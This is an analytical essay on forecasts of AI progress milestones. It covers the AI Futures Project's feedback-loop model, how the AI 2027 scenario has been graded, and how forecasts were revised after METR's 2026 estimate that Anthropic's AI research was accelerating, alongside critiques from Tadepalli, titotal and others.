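| Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
| Artificial superintelligence (ASI) | AI is much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks |

A trend dates the Automated Coder. The later dates come from simulating a feedback loop:

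1. AI does some of the coding, which gives a company more coding labour.
2. Coding labour and computing power together determine how many experiments the company can run. Extra labour achieves less if it has to wait for chips.
3. Research judgement, which the authors call "research taste", determines how much the company learns from each experiment.
4. What it learns improves its software, so the same computing power produces a more capable model. Good ideas also get harder to find, which slows this step over time.
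5. The more capable model codes more and judges research better, and the loop starts again.

Each milestone is therefore a soft prerequisite for the next. People could in principle build a superhuman AI researcher without an Automated Coder, but it would take them longer.

A large speed-up for researchers produces a much smaller one in overall progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, assumes that labour and computing power for experiments matter about equally, so the speed of software progress is proportional to the square root of labour. Overall progress also depends on computing power for training, which companies keep adding. If software and training compute each normally supply half of the growth in capability, making researchers L times as fast makes overall progress (1 + √L)/2 times as fast.

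| Speed of researchers | Speed of software progress | Speed of overall progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times normal | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| 4 times | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| 6 times | 2.4 | 1.7 |
| 9 times | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| 20 times | 4.5 | 2.7 |

The AI Futures Project thinks an Automated Coder would make coding about 20 times as fast. By this rule, overall progress would be at most 2.7 times as fast, and probably less, since coding is only part of research. Reaching the later milestones quickly also requires AI with better research judgement.

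### titotal's objection to the 2025 curve

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a fictional company that automates coding and reaches superintelligence during 2027. The group considered 2027 the most likely single year, but their median dates were later. Co-author Eli Lifland had a median of 2030 for a superhuman coder (a slightly stronger milestone than the Automated Coder), although the group's model gave December 2028.

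That model extrapolated the trend in METR's time horizon and gave substantial weight to a curve on which each doubling takes less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes five months and each later one takes 10% less time than the last, n doublings take 50 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months.

| Doublings needed | Time if every doubling takes 5 months | Time if each takes 10% less than the last |
|---|---|---|
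| 5 | 25 months | 20 months |
| 10 | 50 months | 33 months |
| 20 | 100 months | 44 months |
| Infinitely many | Never | 50 months |

If each doubling takes less time than the last, a target horizon a thousand times longer (ten more doublings) is reached only 11 months later. The date depends mainly on the assumed rate at which doubling times shrink, and hardly at all on the horizon METR measured.

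The physicist and blogger titotal published a long critique of the model. AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* quotes titotal as wanting such a model to have either strong conceptual justification or validation against existing data, and thinking this one had neither. titotal declined to offer an alternative, arguing that another precise forecast would only encourage overconfidence, and advised readers to prefer plans that work across very different futures.

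The AI Futures Project replied that it had never told people to trust the model completely, and that its authors also used other evidence. Lifland's median, which was more than a year later than the model's date, supports this. But the reply also weakens any later claim that the curve succeeded, because the authors had already overridden it with their own judgement.

### Grading the scenario

Lifland and Kokotajlo grade *AI 2027* by comparing the pace of real progress with the pace in the scenario. At a pace of 65%, one month of real time brings as much progress as 0.65 months of the scenario. They estimate that the overall pace in 2025 was about 65%, with large differences between measures.

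| Measure | *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified (software repair), mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |

The overall figure depends on the averaging method. Averaging by category gives 58% to 66%. The 15 individual predictions have a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but seven of them concern computing power, which the authors consider less informative than capability.

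A graphing error made the time-horizon forecast look worse than it was. Progress in METR's 80% horizon was 0.66 times as fast as the AI Futures Project's original curve predicted, but 1.04 times as fast as a correctly drawn curve for the same scenario. In August 2025, a commenter on *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) pointed out that GPT-5's 80% horizon was 25 minutes, while the graph showed four hours by the end of the year. The commenter took this as strong evidence against the model, but readers had only been shown the incorrect curve. The AI Futures Project reported both figures, which is better than reporting only the corrected one, but a forecast corrected after some of the results are in deserves less credit than one that was right from the start.

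The worst result was for the speed-up of AI research, which drives the feedback loop. The authors estimated that it had advanced only about 17% as far as the scenario implied. Much of this gap came from a lower estimate of how much AI had been helping in early 2025, when the scenario began.

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project raised its estimate of the overall pace to between 70% and 90%. Part of the increase may come from dropping old predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores. The group also acknowledged a clear qualitative miss. In the scenario, China's government merges the country's AI projects in mid-2026, and the group saw no sign of this.

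Comparing actual progress with the scenario's pace also gives a forecast. If progress continued at 75% of that pace, the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60% it would arrive in early 2028. This is trend extrapolation applied to a whole scenario instead of a single measurement. It assumes that AI will follow the scenario's path at a constant fraction of the predicted speed, even after AI starts to accelerate research.

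### Dates that moved later, then earlier

The December 2025 model put full coding automation three to five years later than its predecessor had, largely because the AI Futures Project had become less optimistic about how much AI would speed up research before it could fully automate coding. Within four months, the group began moving its dates earlier.

| Forecast made | Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder | Lifland's median |
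|---|---|---|
| Around January 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, attribute the April change mainly to faster growth in METR's time horizon. They had assumed that the horizon doubled every 5.5 months, which Kokotajlo cut to 4 and Lifland to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% horizon required for an Automated Coder from three years of work to one, based on how impressive Claude Opus 4.6 was rather than on a measurement. At four months per doubling, the lower requirement alone brings the date forward by about six months.

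The threshold remained a weakness. By August the authors doubted that any finite time horizon corresponded to an Automated Coder, and they looked for a quantity with a clearer threshold.

### The August 2026 calculation

They chose coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so the part that AI contributes is the uplift minus one. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, assume that this part grows exponentially. If U is today's uplift, U_AC is the uplift at which the Automated Coder arrives and d is the doubling time, the wait is

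d × log₂((U_AC − 1)/(U − 1)).

Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 for the Automated Coder. Uplift minus one must grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months. That puts the Automated Coder in May 2028, counting from mid-August 2026.

All three numbers are uncertain. METR had measured an uplift of only 1.04 to 1.2, but its study probably understated the effect because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic's employees reported an average uplift of 4 in an April 2026 survey, up from 1.25 seven months earlier. Uplift minus one had therefore grown from 0.25 to 3, doubling about every two months. Correcting for Claude Mythos Preview being unusually far ahead of Anthropic's trend lengthened the doubling time to about 3.5 months. Kokotajlo used five months, partly because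 Lifland and Ryan Greenblatt thought growth was slower.

The next table changes one input at a time.

| Uplift today | Doubling time | Uplift at the Automated Coder | Arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 months | 20 | May 2028 |
| 1.2 | 5 months | 20 | May 2029 |
| 4 | 5 months | 20 | September 2027 |
| 2 | 3.5 months | 20 | November 2027 |
| 2 | 5 months | 32 | September 2028 |

The last row uses the full model's median for the uplift at the Automated Coder. Raising the threshold from 20 to 32 delays the date by only four months, while switching between the two estimates of today's uplift moves it by 20 months. The AI Futures Project had found a clearer threshold but knew less about how far away it was.

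In the full model, uplift grows faster as AI takes over more of the coding. The authors also used trends in METR's time horizon and in the leading AI company's revenue. Revenue had grown about tenfold for every 15-point rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index, so they extended that relation to the revenue they thought a company with an Automated Coder would have.

Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave nearly the same date, and this made him somewhat more confident. But he chose the uncertain inputs to all three, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* acknowledges that the authors may have been unconsciously biased towards their existing views, though they tried not to look at the results while choosing inputs. Lifland did look at the simple model's results before setting the uplift inputs.

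The ranges around the medians are also wide. Lifland gave the Automated Coder a 10% chance of arriving by June 2027 and a 10% chance of arriving after October 2070. Brendan Halstead, the third author, had a median of January 2029.

### The November 2026 surprise

For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (5 November 2026), METR examined internal data at Anthropic and interviewed about fifteen employees from August to October (summarised in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). Scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. If so, AI alone was making progress about 1.7 times as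 fast.

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) compared this with their August forecasts. Even in the most aggressive version of the model, which used Kokotajlo's inputs, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been less than 4%. The speed-up was also five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario, though this measure had lagged furthest behind the scenario at the start of the year.

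Kokotajlo's August inputs imply a coding uplift of about 2.5 in early November. Under the simple rule for the feedback loop, that would make overall progress at most 1.3 times as fast, which is why the result was so unexpected. A speed-up of 1.7 requires researchers to work about six times as fast. Cotra estimates that doubling the pace of overall progress would now take an uplift of about ten, because faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff put their own uplift at about 12.

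The size of the model's error depends on how accurate METR's estimate is. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. According to Bot Mutiny, that lower figure may have arisen because the index understated the capabilities of Anthropic's earlier models, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. If the true acceleration was 1.4 and AI caused 80% of it, AI was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.3, which is what the August inputs imply.

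The shape of the acceleration is also uncertain. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) redraws METR's graph and shows that the data also fit a one-off jump when Anthropic introduced its Mythos models, followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before. Under that fit, growth still accelerates substantially, but part of the recent gain would not repeat.

Outsiders can't check the 80%, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it had redacted information that could help its competitors.

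Lifland and colleagues looked for their mistake in both the model's inputs and its structure. They called this analysis highly preliminary and reached no strong conclusion, though one of their leading explanations involves coding by AI close to the Automated Coder level. The missed prediction concerns the help AI gives before it can fully automate coding, a part of the forecast they had made more cautious in December 2025.

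### Simple extrapolations and the refitted model

With its model in doubt, the AI Futures Project forecast the Superhuman AI Researcher in several simpler ways. It also refitted the model by running it many times with different inputs and keeping only the runs that matched the new evidence.

| Method | Date for the Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend recent gains in research judgement in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
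| Extend the labour uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the rise in uplift per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's simple model of the feedback loop | During 2027 |
| AI Futures Model, runs with a speed-up of 1.7 in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The refitted model gives the earliest date partly because it includes the further acceleration that AI causes, which most of the simple extrapolations leave out. The other reason is that it usually assumes AI had already reached the research judgement of a typical human researcher by September 2026. When the authors also required a speed-up of only 1.2 in May 2026, the date became later because most of the remaining runs grew more slowly.

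Refitting of this kind works well if the model's structure is right and only the inputs are uncertain, but it can mislead if the structure is wrong. Fewer than 4% of runs with Kokotajlo's inputs would have reached 1.7, and those that did had extreme inputs. If the real acceleration came from something missing from the model, such as a burst of spending on experiments, refitting would still keep the runs in which AI caused it, and the forecast would project that effect forward. The simple extrapolations are less prone to this error, but they aren't independent of one another, since several use Anthropic's own data.

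All the authors now expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, assuming nobody deliberately slowed development. They gave a 35% to 65% chance that TED-AI would arrive before 2028. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress among them, had given the Superhuman AI Researcher only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

### The case for a slower path

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, at first largely accepted METR's findings, then grew doubtful, partly because METR had ruled out faster growth in training compute as a large part of the explanation but had not ruled out faster growth in experimental compute. A company whose researchers become more productive would want to give them more chips. In the simple rule above, labour and experimental compute multiply, so doubling the compute halves the labour uplift needed to explain a given speed-up.

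Tadepalli also doubts the uplift that staff report. The calculation behind this objection is that a company needs roughly L² times as many people to match one whose researchers work L times as fast. An uplift of 7 would then be equivalent to a 49-fold increase in headcount, and Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best AI. OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question, and their answers implied that a typical researcher would give up 40% of headcount to use the latest models instead of GPT-5.2. By the same calculation, that is an uplift of about 1.3. This figure understates the total effect of AI, since GPT-5.2 was already useful, but the gap between 1.3 and 12 shows how much the estimate depends on the wording of the question.

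Some economists think that extra research labour achieves little without more computing power for experiments. Davidson (2026) replies in *Updates from METR report* that if extra labour has already roughly doubled the pace of progress, a shortage of computing power cannot have been holding research back severely. Davidson accepts that a shortage could do so later, and finds that version of the economists' argument more plausible. The reply works only if labour caused the acceleration. If Tadepalli is right that experimental compute was about as important as AI's help, the same data are compatible with a compute bottleneck.

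Tadepalli also points out that people who expect a slow path often accept that AI will automate AI research, but doubt that this will quickly lead to AI that beats experts in every other field, where data may take years to collect. METR's evidence neither supports nor undermines this doubt, because METR studied only AI research. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz takes an intermediate position. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), he puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at a little under 50%, and warns against treating superintelligence that year as the baseline.

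### Whether anything has tested the sequence

Nobody can compute a pairwise order score for the four milestones until one of them arrives. Even then, a perfect score would mean little, because the milestones' definitions determine much of the order. AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks can also do AI research, and superintelligence is by definition even more capable. Someone who didn't know about the feedback loop would list the milestones in the same order.

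The dependency model could be wrong that AI speeds up AI research, or that the speed-up makes the later milestones arrive in quick succession. METR's report supports the first claim but provides little evidence about the second, since the acceleration it measured came before any company was known to have an Automated Coder. The AI Futures Project's November forecasts imply a short gap between the later milestones, with a Superhuman AI Researcher expected during 2027 and roughly even odds of TED-AI by the end of that year. If TED-AI took another decade, the dependency model would have failed even though the order was right.

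In the AI Futures Project's model, AI automates coding before research judgement. Some early evidence casts doubt on this order. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* cites preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts at research judgement on tasks with checkable answers. If that holds for research in general, the two abilities are developing at the same time, and the coding trend may be a poor guide to when the later stages begin. However, AI does best on checkable tasks, and METR's staff did not find any of the AI models' designs for new AI tests useful.

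Halstead suggests a possible prerequisite that the model leaves out. However well AI codes, companies may still need human engineers until it is also trustworthy and reasons carefully. Weaknesses in these areas have presumably limited uplift already, so the trend reflects them to some extent. If trustworthiness and careful reasoning improve more slowly than coding skill, they will become the main obstacle and growth in uplift will slow.

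Comparing companies could also test the loop. If AI's help with research now largely determines progress, the company with the best internal models should extend its lead. Tadepalli points out that Google DeepMind instead caught up on public benchmarks in the autumn of 2026, although its internal models had seemed weaker than those of OpenAI and Anthropic. This is one case, and the leaders may be holding back stronger models, but evidence like this could count against the loop before any of the four milestones arrives.

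Deliberate slowdowns would make the forecasts harder to test. Since August, the AI Futures Project has forecast what will happen if developers go as fast as is technically feasible. If a company or government slows development, a missed date will not show that the forecast was wrong, and a long gap between two milestones will not show that the feedback loop was weak.
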